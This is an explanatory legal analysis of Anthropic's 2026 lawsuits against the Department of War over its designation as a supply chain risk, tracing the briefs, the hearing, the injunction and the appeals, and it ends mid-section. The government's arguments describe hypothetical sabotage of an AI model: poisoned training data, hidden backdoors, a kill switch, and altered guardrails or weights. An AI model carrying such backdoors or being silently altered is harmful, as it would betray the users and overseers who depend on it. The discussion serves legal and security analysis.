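# The US government's defense in Anthropic v. Department of War

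## The contract dispute and the three government actions

*Anthropic v. Department of War* refers to two lawsuits that the American AI company Anthropic filed on March 9, 2026. The Department of War is the Department of Defense, which has used the newer name as a secondary title since a September 2025 executive order. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its AI model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets with no person involved. In response, the government ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. It also designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a formal finding that a supplier's products expose military systems to possible sabotage or subversion. No American company had received that designation before.

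Much of the underlying dispute is not at issue in the San Francisco lawsuit. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the case, wrote in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that everyone, including Anthropic, agreed the Department could stop using Claude and find another supplier. The parties disagree about whether the government could lawfully go further. The government therefore has to justify the additional measures, and arguing that the military may choose its own tools does little to justify them.

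### How the military came to use Claude

Claude is a large language model, a system that learns patterns in language from very large datasets and produces text in response to prompts. With access to other software, it can also carry out tasks with little or no supervision. American defense and intelligence agencies began using it in November 2024 through Palantir Technologies, a data-analysis contractor. In March 2025 the Department started using Claude Gov, a separate set of models that Anthropic built for national security customers. Anthropic offers these models only to people who work in classified environments, according to its *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*.

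The Department's counterintelligence and security agency spent 18 months vetting Anthropic, then granted it a Top Secret facility clearance, which allowed it to support classified projects. In July 2025 the Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), three other American AI companies received contracts with the same ceiling. In August, Anthropic and the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the government, announced a deal to offer Claude Gov to all three branches.

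Throughout this period, Anthropic limited what the military could do with Claude. These limits were promises in a contract, unlike the safeguards that Anthropic trains into the model, which affect how it responds to a request. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) treats it as undisputed that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the military usage policy and could not directly see how the Department used the model. The policy was looser than the civilian one. By January 2026 it permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

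This history is awkward for the government, which cleared, certified and paid Anthropic while both prohibitions were in force. The government argues that the risk grew during the contract negotiations, so the order of events over the following months is important.

### The negotiations

Talks began in the fall of 2025 over a plan to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a Department AI platform. The Department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept a term letting the Department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy, instructing officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Department contract for AI services. That helps the government somewhat, because Anthropic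 was refusing a term that the Department by then wanted from every AI supplier.

Under that term, only the law would limit what the military did with Claude. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought the law did not limit surveillance enough. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), he pointed out that the government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but a capable AI system could combine them into a picture of a person's whole life, for enormous numbers of people. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defense, but he objected to having current models run them because he thought the models were too unreliable. He said the Department had declined an offer of joint research on the problem.

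The Department held that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. On this view, a commander who depends on a supplier's product should not also need the supplier's approval to use it. Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering and a principal negotiator for the Department, told reporters in February that a company cannot sell AI to the Department and then stop the Department from doing its work with it. This position did not require believing that Anthropic would sabotage anything, but the government would eventually need to argue that there was a risk of sabotage as well.

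Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language from December 4, 2025, until March 4, 2026. On January 15, Amodei wrote that his proposals were based on knowledge of how the models behave and fail, and that he was not second-guessing the Department's operational expertise. He offered more than once to help the military move to another supplier if the two sides could not agree. Meanwhile, the argument had become public. Amodei published an essay in January calling for "bright red lines" against abuses of AI within democracies, and discussed the subject with the *New York Times* on February 12. News reports quoted Hegseth as saying that the Department would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars".

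The two sides met on February 24. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, attended, and the government has not disputed her account. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He added that the Department had plenty of other suppliers who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He did not say that Claude was insecure or compromised. He then said that unless Anthropic accepted "all lawful uses" by 5:00 p.m. on February 27, the Department would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Department, the Department's partners and every other agency. He also raised possibly using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

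Two days later, on February 26, Amodei publicly refused to change the two restrictions, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede to their request". In the same statement, he acknowledged that the Department makes military decisions and may choose its contractors, and he repeated the offer of a smooth transition.

### What the government ordered

At 3:47 p.m. Eastern time on February 27, before the deadline had passed, President Trump posted on Truth Social that he was directing every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology" (the Presidential Directive). He wrote that the government would not do business with the company again, and that agencies already using its products, such as the Department of War, would have six months to phase them out. He warned of "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was unhelpful during that period. The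 order reached far beyond the military. Judge Lin gave the example of the National Endowment for the Arts, which could no longer have used Claude to design its website.

Hegseth followed on X at 5:14 p.m., in a post that Anthropic's *Petition for Review* (2026) reproduces in full (the Hegseth Directive). He accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" and of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. He directed the Department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and declared that, effective immediately, no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic" (the contractor ban). Read literally, the ban would have disqualified a defense contractor for running a customer-service chatbot on Claude, even if the chatbot had no connection to military work. Anthropic was to keep serving the Department for up to six months. Neither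 Trump nor Hegseth cited a statute.

The formal designation came after the announcement. On March 2, Michael completed a four-page risk analysis (the Michael memo). Two other senior officials attached it to a joint recommendation, and Hegseth signed the determination on March 3. Anthropic received two letters the next day. One invoked 10 U.S.C. § 3252 (Section 3252), a 2010 defense procurement law. The other invoked 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (Section 4713), part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Under both laws, Hegseth found that using Anthropic's products presented a supply chain risk, that excluding them was necessary to protect national security, and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. Both designations took effect immediately and had no end date.

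As written, the designation is much narrower than the posts of February 27. Under Section 3252, it bars Anthropic from supplying national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or for the command of forces, as either a contractor or a subcontractor. The Section 4713 notice covers all Anthropic products that fall within that statute's definitions, including those supplied through subcontracts. The D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026) of April 8 states that the Department had canceled its contracts with Anthropic, begun removing Claude from its systems, and forbidden other contractors to use Anthropic on the Department's work. Those contractors could still use Claude for other customers, which the contractor ban would have prohibited if taken literally.

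Negotiations continued after Hegseth signed the determination on March 3. The next morning, Michael sent Amodei revised contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In his March 2 memo, Michael had described Anthropic as a hostile party and an unacceptable threat to national security.

### Why there are two lawsuits

Anthropic went to two courts because Congress provided different routes for challenging the two designations. A company that receives notice of an exclusion under Section 4713 has 60 days to petition the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, and the 2018 Act bars any other court from reviewing the action. Those rules do not cover Section 3252, so Anthropic challenged the designation under that section in the ordinary way, in a federal trial court in San Francisco. It also challenged the Presidential Directive and the Hegseth Directive there, naming many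 other agencies as defendants alongside the Department.

Anthropic made largely the same claims in both courts. It argued that the government had punished it for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it the fair procedure that the Fifth Amendment guarantees. It also argued that each designation exceeded the relevant statute and was arbitrary. In San Francisco the arbitrariness argument rests on the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law under which courts can set aside unlawful or unreasoned agency decisions. But a victory in one court does not undo the designation under review in the other, so Anthropic could persuade Judge Lin on every point and still be shut out of military procurement under Section 4713.

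Lawsuits are slow, and Anthropic said it was losing business by the day. With its San Francisco complaint it therefore asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that blocks an action while the lawsuit continues. Judge Lin gave the government until March 17 to respond. The Supreme Court set out the test for such an order in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). A plaintiff must establish that:

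- it is likely to succeed on its legal claims;
- it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order;
- the balance of hardships between the parties tips in its favor;
- an injunction is in the public interest.

When the government opposes the order, courts treat the last two requirements as one. A finding of likely success is a prediction, and the same judge can rule differently once all the evidence is in. Irreparable harm is harm that a later judgment could not repair. Lost revenue often does not qualify because a plaintiff who wins can collect damages, but the D.C. Circuit accepted that Anthropic's losses would qualify if the company could not recover them from the government.

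Since a plaintiff must satisfy every requirement of the test, the government could defeat the motion by winning on one. The D.C. Circuit applied a very similar test when Anthropic asked it to suspend the Section 4713 designation during the case. On April 8, a three-judge panel denied the request, although it expected Anthropic to suffer some irreparable harm and called its legal challenges substantial. The panel did not decide whether those challenges were likely to succeed. It reasoned that a financial risk to one company weighed less than a court's interference in how the military obtains AI during an active conflict.

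The government lost in San Francisco on August 27, 2026, when Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It won in the D.C. Circuit on September 25, when the panel upheld the Section 4713 designation by two votes to one. The Department may therefore keep removing Anthropic's products from its systems. Anthropic has asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) assessed its chances in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*

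## What the brief of March 17 argued

The Justice Department filed the government's brief opposing the preliminary injunction on March 17, 2026, eight days after Anthropic sued. Two of the department's lawyers, James Harlow and Christian Dibblee, had entered appearances for every defendant, from the Department of War to the National Endowment for the Arts, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. The government asked Judge Lin to deny the injunction entirely. It could have given up the government-wide ban or the contractor ban to make the designation easier to defend, but it conceded nothing significant, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observed in *Anthropic vs. DoW #5* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

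### The evidence filed with it

The government attached to its brief the administrative record, the documents an agency certifies as the basis of its decision. The record included Hegseth's determination of March 3, the joint recommendation from two senior officials, the Michael memo and the letters to Congress. Anthropic received its designation letters on March 4 but first saw the memo, which contained the actual reasons, when the government filed the brief.

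Michael also signed a declaration dated March 17. Department regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael runs research and engineering. He said that after several reorganizations in 2025 his office had taken over supply chain assessments for AI because of its "institutional and subject matter expertise". He also said that the memo's charge that Anthropic's leaders had questioned a military use of Claude referred to a comment an unnamed Anthropic executive had made to a software vendor supporting the Department's operations.

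The government wanted to keep one exhibit from the public, a 13-page "Due Diligence Preliminary Report" on Anthropic by a private vendor, dated February 26. According to Mowshowitz, the government said that it had a confidentiality agreement with the vendor and that publication would reveal the vendor's assessment methods. It also would not name the vendor. Mowshowitz objected that these reasons would justify sealing almost any report.

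The vendor's report was the only exhibit that could have shown a concern about Anthropic's products before Hegseth publicly ordered the designation. Every other document the government offered in support of the designation dates from March 2 or later, after the order. The report itself came two days after Hegseth's ultimatum. In an opinion of March 26, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the report did not corroborate the risks on which the Department relied.

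### The argument in six steps

Reduced to its premises, the government's case was this:

1. Anthropic refused a contract term, which is conduct and not speech.
2. Anthropic's conduct destroyed the Department's trust in it.
3. AI models are easy to manipulate, so a supplier the Department does not trust could disable or alter one in wartime.
4. That possibility is a "supply chain risk" as Congress defined the term.
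5. Courts should defer to the military's judgment about such a risk.
6. Anthropic faces no irreparable harm without an injunction.

The claim about irreparable harm does not depend on the others, and it would have been enough to defeat the motion by itself.

### Conduct and speech

The First Amendment forbids officials from punishing a company for its opinions, but the government is generally free to look for a supplier whose terms suit it better. The government's lawyers argued that its dispute with Anthropic was about terms. They wrote that the President acted only when Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions, and that this refusal "is conduct, not protected speech". They also asserted that "no one has purported to restrict Anthropic's expressive activity". Queen quoted both passages in the Reuters article *Trump administration defends Anthropic blacklisting in US court*.

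The order of events is the best support for this premise. Anthropic and Amodei had campaigned publicly for AI safety for years, and the government had kept buying from the company. The government took the three actions after Anthropic refused the "all lawful uses" term. The lawyers concluded that if Anthropic had accepted the term, "the challenged actions would not have occurred".

The government also tried to narrow the dispute. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit* reported that the filing included a statement that the Department "has no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which it called illegal, and did not want to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If that is right, the parties largely agreed about how to use Claude and disagreed about who should have the final say. But it also makes Anthropic's two restrictions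 look less burdensome to the military, since they prohibited things the Department said it did not want to do.

### The loss of trust

To justify doing more than changing suppliers, the government had to explain why Anthropic had become dangerous as well as inconvenient. Its lawyers wrote in the brief that the company's behavior had led the Department to question whether it was "a trusted partner", as quoted in AFP's *Anthropic AI an unacceptable risk to military, US govt says* (2026). They also called Anthropic a "hostile and untrustworthy corporate owner". *DOJ Defends Labeling Anthropic A Security Risk* (Lotshaw, 2026) reports that they accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the Department, a word Trump and Hegseth had both used on February 27.

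The detail comes from the Michael memo, in which Michael described a risk that grew over the course of the negotiations:

- Anthropic insisted on terms that would constrain the Department beyond what the law requires.
- It asserted that it should have "an approval role in the operational decision chain".
- In the final weeks it used the talks for its own public relations and behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".
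- During active military operations, its leadership questioned a use of Claude that its existing contract with the prime contractor clearly permitted.

The last item is the closest Michael came to describing interference with an operation. Mowshowitz identified it as a phone call to Palantir about the use of Claude in the January 2026 raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. The Department's worry is understandable, since a supplier that asks questions after one operation might try to prevent the next while it is under way. But Michael did not describe any step that Anthropic took to stop the raid. His complaint about the press is also hard to reconcile with the lawyers' position that speech had nothing to do with the decision.

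The lawyers' statement about what would have happened if Anthropic had signed raises another problem, because a company willing to sabotage a military system could do so just as easily after agreeing to "all lawful uses." The government's best answer is probably that signing would have removed the motive for sabotage, since a supplier with no red lines has nothing to enforce.

### Why an AI model is easy to tamper with

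The government's lawyers wrote that "AI systems are acutely vulnerable to manipulation," in a passage quoted by the Washington Examiner. They argued that Anthropic might try to switch off its technology or "preemptively alter the behavior of its model" before or during a military operation if it felt that the military was crossing one of its red lines.

The Michael memo describes several ways this could happen. Someone with privileged access could "subtly poison the training data", which means adding examples to the material a model learns from so that it later behaves badly. A model's performance could also "drift", or get worse, as Anthropic introduced new data. Michael also warned that Anthropic might disable the software, or change the model's guardrails and weights without the Department's consent. Weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine a model's responses. Engineers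 can search an ordinary program's source code for hidden instructions, but nobody can yet do this reliably with billions of weights. The Department would be operating what Michael called a "black box", possibly with hidden biases or backdoors.

The two officials gave a simpler reason in their joint recommendation. They wrote that Anthropic had the "potential" to subvert its product because it kept both the ability and the need to update it continuously. Their concern was that Anthropic could make a change through the next update, without tampering with the version already in use. That concern applies to every company that updates its software, so the government needed the claim about lost trust to explain why it had singled out Anthropic. Anthropic replied with sworn declarations that it had no access to Claude once the model was running on the military's systems.

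### Fitting the statute

Section 3252 concerns the ways "an adversary may" sabotage a national security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", or otherwise subvert the system in order to spy on it or degrade it. Disabling Claude during an operation would plainly be sabotage, and secretly retraining it to refuse certain orders would introduce an unwanted function.

The word "may" helps the government most. Congress wrote about a risk, so the Secretary does not have to wait for a supplier to do something. The government's lawyers therefore emphasized what Anthropic might do later, writing that Trump and Hegseth "were motivated by concerns about Anthropic's potential future conduct" if it kept its access to government systems.

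"Adversary" and "maliciously" are harder for the government to satisfy, because a company that announces its restrictions and then argues for them in a negotiation does not obviously fit either word. Michael seems to have drafted his memo with this in mind. He called Anthropic a "hostile party", wrote of access "with malintent", and used the statute's exact phrase, "maliciously introduce unwanted function". Whether the facts in his memo justify that language became one of the main issues in both courts.

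### Deference to the military

The government wanted Judge Lin to leave the assessment of risk to the Department. The brief's wording reflects this. After describing what Anthropic might do to its model, the brief adds that "DoW deemed that an unacceptable risk to national security". On this approach, a judge asks whether the Department could reasonably have reached that conclusion, not whether she would have reached it herself.

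Courts have good reasons for restraint here. Military officials know more than judges about how their systems could fail in combat, and they are responsible if a system fails. Congress also gave the decision under Section 3252 to the Secretary. The government's lawyers relied on that choice when they wrote that the public has an interest in the government carrying out "statutes enacted by representatives of its people".

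The government's claim to deference is strongest for a prediction about how a supplier might behave, and much weaker for the meaning of "adversary" or for whether officials punished a company for its opinions. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court deferred to the government's judgment about national security but said that national security concerns do not excuse courts from enforcing the First Amendment.

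### Harm to each side

The government denied that Anthropic would suffer irreparable harm. The designation itself excluded the company from a limited set of military contracts, and Anthropic still had its private customers. The government also suggested that the losses were not irreparable because Anthropic could recover them by suing for breach of contract in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims for money against the United States.

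The government made a similar argument in a separate D.C. Circuit filing, which MLex covered on March 19 in *Anthropic won't be irreparably harmed by risk designation, US government says* (2026). The government wrote that Anthropic "has no right to contract with the Department". That is difficult to dispute, but it doesn't address customers outside the government who leave because of the label.

As the harm to the government that the court should weigh, the lawyers cited the risk that Anthropic would sabotage a model inside national security systems. They also asked Judge Lin to make Anthropic post a bond, a sum held as security in case the injunction proved mistaken, because the government might have to pay for "unneeded and unwanted uses" of Claude. Both arguments assume that an injunction would force the government to keep using Claude, but Anthropic had already accepted that the Department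 could stop.

### The President's order, Hegseth's post and the lack of notice

The six steps mostly support the formal designation. The brief argued separately for the other two actions, and its lawyers complained that Anthropic had "lumped them together". They wrote that the Presidential Directive came from the President's "Article II power to supervise the Executive Branch", meaning his constitutional authority over federal agencies. Hegseth had acted under a statute, Section 3252. The distinction helps the government because Section 3252 does not allow a ban across all agencies, but that limit would not matter to the President's order if he needed no statute. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Officials Fire Back at Anthropic Over AI Tool Ban* (2026) quoted the broader justification that Anthropic's terms of service "have become unacceptable to the Executive Branch" for national security reasons.

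The Hegseth Directive was harder to defend because Hegseth had posted it before the Department completed any of the steps in Section 3252. The lawyers argued that the directive was not a final agency action and that the later designation had absorbed it. Courts generally review only final actions under the Administrative Procedure Act. If Judge Lin had agreed, she could have rejected Anthropic's claims against the directive under that Act without deciding whether the contractor ban was lawful.

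Anthropic had also complained that it received no warning and no chance to respond. The lawyers replied that the Constitution did not require a prior hearing, because the government had not imposed a "complete prohibition of the right to engage in a calling". They added that a hearing afterwards is enough when the government must act quickly. They also pointed out that Congress had not required prior notice in Section 3252, and had allowed the Secretary to limit what he discloses.

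### What the government left out

Some of the government's omissions were factual. Anthropic's head of policy had sworn that, to her knowledge, nobody at the Department had ever suggested that Claude was insecure or compromised, and the government submitted nothing to contradict her. It offered no evidence that the danger had become urgent by February 27. The record contains Hegseth's statement that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, but no account of which alternatives anyone had considered. The government also did not dispute that its actions would discourage an ordinary company from speaking out, which is one element of a retaliation claim.

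Mowshowitz noticed that the lawyers also left out the story about a hypothetical hypersonic missile attack that had featured widely in public accounts of the negotiations. The lawyers did defend the Department's continued reliance on Claude. They saw no contradiction between calling Anthropic a security risk and still using its model in wartime, or between that label and Hegseth's threat to compel the company to supply it. They have a point, since a military that depends heavily on a product has more to lose if the supplier turns against it. But the same dependence makes it odd that nobody raised the concern earlier.

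### No outside support

Judge Lin's *Order re Amicus Curiae Briefs* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) let people who were not parties to the case submit their views in amicus briefs without asking permission. Opponents of the injunction had until 5:00 p.m. on March 17 to file. According to Mowshowitz, nobody filed in support of the government.

Anthropic's supporters included Microsoft, employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity, the Cato Institute, a federal employees' union, and a group of Catholic theologians, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse docket. The Abolitionist Law Center filed a brief supporting neither side. The number of amicus briefs is weak evidence of who is right on the law, and several of Anthropic's supporters had commercial reasons to worry about the precedent. Former service secretaries and retired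 senior officers warned in their brief that the government's actions would "materially detract from military readiness and operational safety". Their brief was more awkward for the government, which was asking the court to trust military judgment.

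## Judge Lin's skepticism at the March 24 hearing and her injunction of March 26

On March 23, the day before the hearing, Judge Lin issued a list of questions for the lawyers. According to MLex's *US judge previews questions for Anthropic, government ahead of injunction hearing* (2026), she asked about discrepancies between the social media posts and the formal designation, and about whether the Department had given Congress proper notice. She also asked what evidence showed that Anthropic had "ongoing access to or control over Claude" after delivering it, as quoted in All Rise News' *Judge seems to doubt Pentagon's attempt to 'cripple' Anthropic is legal*. Michael had asserted in his memo that Anthropic could alter the model, but he had not explained how it would gain access.

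Newsday (2026) reported that the March 24 hearing lasted 90 minutes. Eric Hamilton, a deputy assistant attorney general, argued for the government, and Michael Mongan of the law firm WilmerHale argued for Anthropic.

### The judge's opening statement

Lin began by saying it was not her role to decide who was right in what she called a "fascinating public policy debate." Her question was whether the government had "violated the law" when it did more than drop Claude and find a more permissive vendor (Gerut, 2026, *'Attempted corporate murder'*).

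Lin accepted at the outset that the military was free to run operations without a supplier's approval, which took away the government's most appealing argument. She wanted a reason for the three further measures.

Judge Lin doubted that the measures were justified, because they did not seem "tailored to the stated national security concern". CBS News' *Judge calls Pentagon's moves against AI firm Anthropic "troubling"* quotes her as saying that if the Department was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude". Keeping Claude away from the National Endowment for the Arts does nothing to protect a military chain of command. When officials do far more than their stated purpose requires, a judge may also suspect that they had another purpose.

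Lin said the measures looked "like an attempt to cripple Anthropic". She said the Department seemed to be punishing the company for trying to bring "public scrutiny" to the contract dispute, which would violate the First Amendment. The Washington Examiner's *Judge suggests Pentagon's 'supply-chain risk' label is 'punishing' Anthropic* quotes these remarks. She also mentioned the phrase "attempted corporate murder", but said she did not know "if it's murder". Gerut traced the phrase to an X post by Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump. A group of investors had quoted the post in an amicus brief.

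### What the government's lawyer answered

Lin first asked about Hegseth's post. Hamilton said that the contractor ban had no legal effect, a position Lin found "pretty surprising", according to Axios' *Judge questions Pentagon's "troubling" Anthropic actions* (2026). Section 3252 requires the Secretary to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he considered. Hamilton also conceded that Hegseth's letters contained no such discussion, S&P Global reported.

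Hamilton did answer the suggestion that the Department could just stop using Claude. The military gets much of its software through contractors, so Claude could remain in its systems inside another company's product after the Department stopped using it directly. He said the Department should not have to go through its contracts one at a time when Congress had provided a tool for the situation. This is a reasonable defense of a designation that reaches subcontractors, but it does not support the ban on civilian agencies using Claude.

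Hamilton then weakened the government's argument by agreeing that a contractor could still use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, under a general license to write software for a national security system, according to the opinion Lin later issued for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. If the Department feared hidden flaws from Anthropic, code written by Claude would be an obvious place to look for them.

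Hamilton said the risk of sabotage came from future software updates. He said the worry was that Anthropic would stop "merely raising concerns" and start to "manipulate the software" to control how the military used it. *Judge appears skeptical of Pentagon arguments in legal fight over Anthropic* (Charalambous, 2026) quoted these remarks and reported that Hamilton also raised the possibility of a "kill switch". But Hamilton knew of no evidence that Anthropic could update a model on the Department's systems without the Department's consent, and he said an audit was under way.

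Three weeks after Hegseth signed the designation, the Department was still checking whether the sabotage it feared was technically possible. Section 3252 covers future risks, but a supplier with no means of sabotage poses little risk, even if it is hostile. According to Bloomberg Government's *Judge Calls US Government Ban on Anthropic AI 'Troubling'* (2026), Mongan replied that the Department can review any model before deploying it, and that Anthropic cannot stop or change a deployed model or see how the military is using it.

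### Whether a stubborn vendor is a risk

Lin pointed out that most software vendors could presumably sabotage their own products. She asked whether the Department thought that a vendor became a supply chain risk by being stubborn about contract terms.

Hamilton said no. He told her that Anthropic was "not just acting stubbornly" but was raising concerns about how the Department used Claude in missions, including uses that the existing terms allowed. He was distinguishing a company that bargains hard over a contract from one that questions military operations after signing it.

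Lin called this "a pretty low bar" and asked whether a vendor could meet it just by insisting on certain terms and asking "annoying questions". She also wondered why someone who questioned how things worked would be suspected of building a kill switch. Mongan argued that Anthropic had behaved unlike a saboteur, who "is not going to get into a public spat" but would accept the government's terms and do the damage later.

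Hamilton's answer also undercut the brief's claim that the government had responded to conduct and not to speech. Raising concerns is hard to describe as anything except speech. By relying on Anthropic's questions to show that it was dangerous, Hamilton suggested that the government had acted because of what the company said.

Hamilton asked for "substantial deference" on what counts as a security risk and said Anthropic had shown itself to be an "untrustworthy and unreliable partner". He also made an argument that was not in the brief, based on *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968). In that case the Supreme Court weighed a public employee's right to speak against the government's interests as an employer, and later decisions extended the approach to contractors. Lin later ruled that the government had raised *Pickering* too late. She added that it would have lost under that test anyway,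 because it had not tried to show that its interests outweighed Anthropic's.

### From remarks to preliminary findings

Lin's remarks at the March 24 hearing were not binding. Judges often put the harshest version of an argument to the lawyer defending it, and some then rule for that lawyer. Lin issued a 43-page opinion and a separate three-page injunction, both dated March 26, although some accounts date the injunction March 24.

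Unlike her remarks at the hearing, Lin's opinion had legal consequences, but its findings were preliminary, made 17 days into the lawsuit. She made final findings on August 27. In March she did not decide whether Trump had exceeded his own powers, because she could block his order on other grounds. In August she decided that claim in the government's favor (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

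### The claims she expected Anthropic to win

**Retaliation for speech.** A company claiming retaliation has to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win by proving it would have done the same thing anyway. Lin found that Anthropic would probably succeed against all three government measures. Amodei's public statements about military AI were plainly protected, she wrote, so she did not need to decide whether private contract negotiations are protected too. As evidence of motive, she relied on Hegseth's attacks on Anthropic's "rhetoric" and "ideology", and on Michael's inclusion of its hostility "through the press" among his reasons for distrusting it.

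The government's lawyers had argued that nothing would have happened if Anthropic had accepted the "all lawful uses" term. Lin replied that this was "the wrong question" and that the government had to show it would have taken the same measures if Anthropic had refused the term and kept quiet about it. She thought an ordinary contract impasse would have ended with the Department dropping Claude.

Lin also addressed a recent decision that favored the government. In *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that reviews Lin's rulings, found that hostile remarks in a sheet of talking points did not prove retaliation. The executive order in that case contained no retaliatory language and had a legitimate national security basis. Lin wrote that Trump and Hegseth, in contrast, had expressed hostility in the directives themselves,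 and that the government had identified no security reason for such sweeping bans.

Lin's account of the timing is more open to challenge. She wrote that the government turned against Anthropic only after the company took the dispute public. But Hegseth threatened the designation on February 24, two days before Amodei publicly refused, and he tied the threat to the contract term. This sequence makes the contract a more plausible motive than Lin allowed, though it does not rule out retaliation, because Amodei had been discussing the subject in public since January.

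**Lack of fair procedure.** The Fifth Amendment generally requires the government to warn a company and hear its side before taking away a protected interest. The government argued that Anthropic lost no such interest because it could still sell to private customers. Lin disagreed, reasoning that officials can deprive a company of "liberty", in the constitutional sense, by both damaging its reputation and broadly shutting it out of its line of business.

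Judge Lin accepted that in an emergency the government can act first and hold a hearing later, but she found no evidence of an emergency. She wrote that the two sides had done business for over a year on the terms the government now objected to, and that the Department planned to take six months to remove Claude. Anthropic also said in a declaration that the Department had misunderstood how its technology worked, and an earlier hearing might have let the company explain it.

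Under the Administrative Procedure Act, Lin considered the designation and the Hegseth Directive, but not the President's order. She read Section 3252 as a law about hacking and other covert acts. The law's 2010 Senate committee report described suppliers introducing counterfeit or malicious code, which has little in common with a company openly arguing over a contract. Lin assumed, without deciding, that an American company could be an "adversary", but she rejected the "Orwellian notion" that the government could brand such a company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it.

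She also worried about how far the government's theory would extend. Nearly any technology supplier can update its product, and the Department could come to distrust nearly any supplier during a hard negotiation. If those two facts were enough, she wrote, the statute's limits on the Secretary would be meaningless. She also found that the Department had probably skipped required steps and that its stated reasons were probably a pretext.

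### Harm and the cost of an injunction

A likely violation of constitutional rights is enough to establish irreparable harm, but Lin also considered the commercial damage. Three nearly signed deals worth more than $180 million in total had collapsed, and Anthropic's chief financial officer projected that the company could lose between hundreds of millions and several billion dollars in 2026 revenue. The government had suggested that Anthropic sue for the money in the Court of Federal Claims. Lin answered that Anthropic was challenging policies that excluded it, not the breach of a particular contract, and that that court could not award damages for such policies.

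Lin gave no weight to the danger of sabotage, the only specific harm the government cited, because her injunction would not require the Department to keep Claude in its systems. For the same reason, she set the bond at $100.

### What she blocked and what she left alone

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) barred 17 agencies from carrying out the Presidential Directive or any action they had taken in response to it. It barred Hegseth and the Department from enforcing the contractor ban and the Section 3252 designation. Lin also suspended the effective date of the Hegseth Directive and the designation, so neither had legal force while the case proceeded.

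The list of agencies depended on evidence that Anthropic had failed to provide before the hearing. Lin let it file proof immediately afterwards that the other agencies used Claude or helped others use it, and gave the government another 24 hours to respond. She left out the Executive Office of the President because nothing in the record showed that it had done anything to carry out the President's order.

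The injunction restored the situation as it stood on February 27, before Trump and Hegseth posted. Officials could still do anything that had been lawful then. Lin wrote that the Department did not have to use Anthropic's products and could move to other AI providers, as long as it followed the ordinary rules. The injunction did not cover the Section 4713 designation, which was before the D.C. Circuit.

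### The seven-day delay and the appeal

Lin postponed the injunction for seven days so that the government could ask the Ninth Circuit for an emergency stay, which would have kept the injunction on hold during an appeal. Anthropic did not oppose the delay. On April 2 the Justice Department filed notice that it would appeal (Bloomberg Government, *DOJ to Appeal Court Order Halting Trump's Ban on Anthropic AI*, 2026). It did not seek the emergency stay, and the injunction took effect.

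The government had warned of sabotage in wartime, but its response was relaxed. The injunction required little of the military, which helps explain this. The military could continue removing Claude and still had the Section 4713 designation.

The government told Lin in a status report on April 6 that it was complying with the injunction. The Department had sent its senior leaders a memorandum on April 2, according to MLex's *US says it's in compliance with injunction blocking Anthropic risk designation* (2026). Mondaq (2026) adds that the government had rescinded its guidance restricting Anthropic and restored access to the company's products.

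On April 22 the government asked the Ninth Circuit to put the appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit had decided the parallel case, arguing that the two cases overlapped and that the D.C. Circuit was moving faster. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse docket, the Ninth Circuit agreed on April 27 and gave the government until 21 days after the end of the D.C. Circuit case to file a motion about what should happen next.

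## Whether refusing contract terms can make a supplier a sabotage risk

The Secretary of War can use Section 3252 only against a "supply chain risk" as Congress defined it. Anthropic had openly refused a contract term and explained why. The government therefore had to argue that this open refusal pointed to a danger of sabotage.

### The definition

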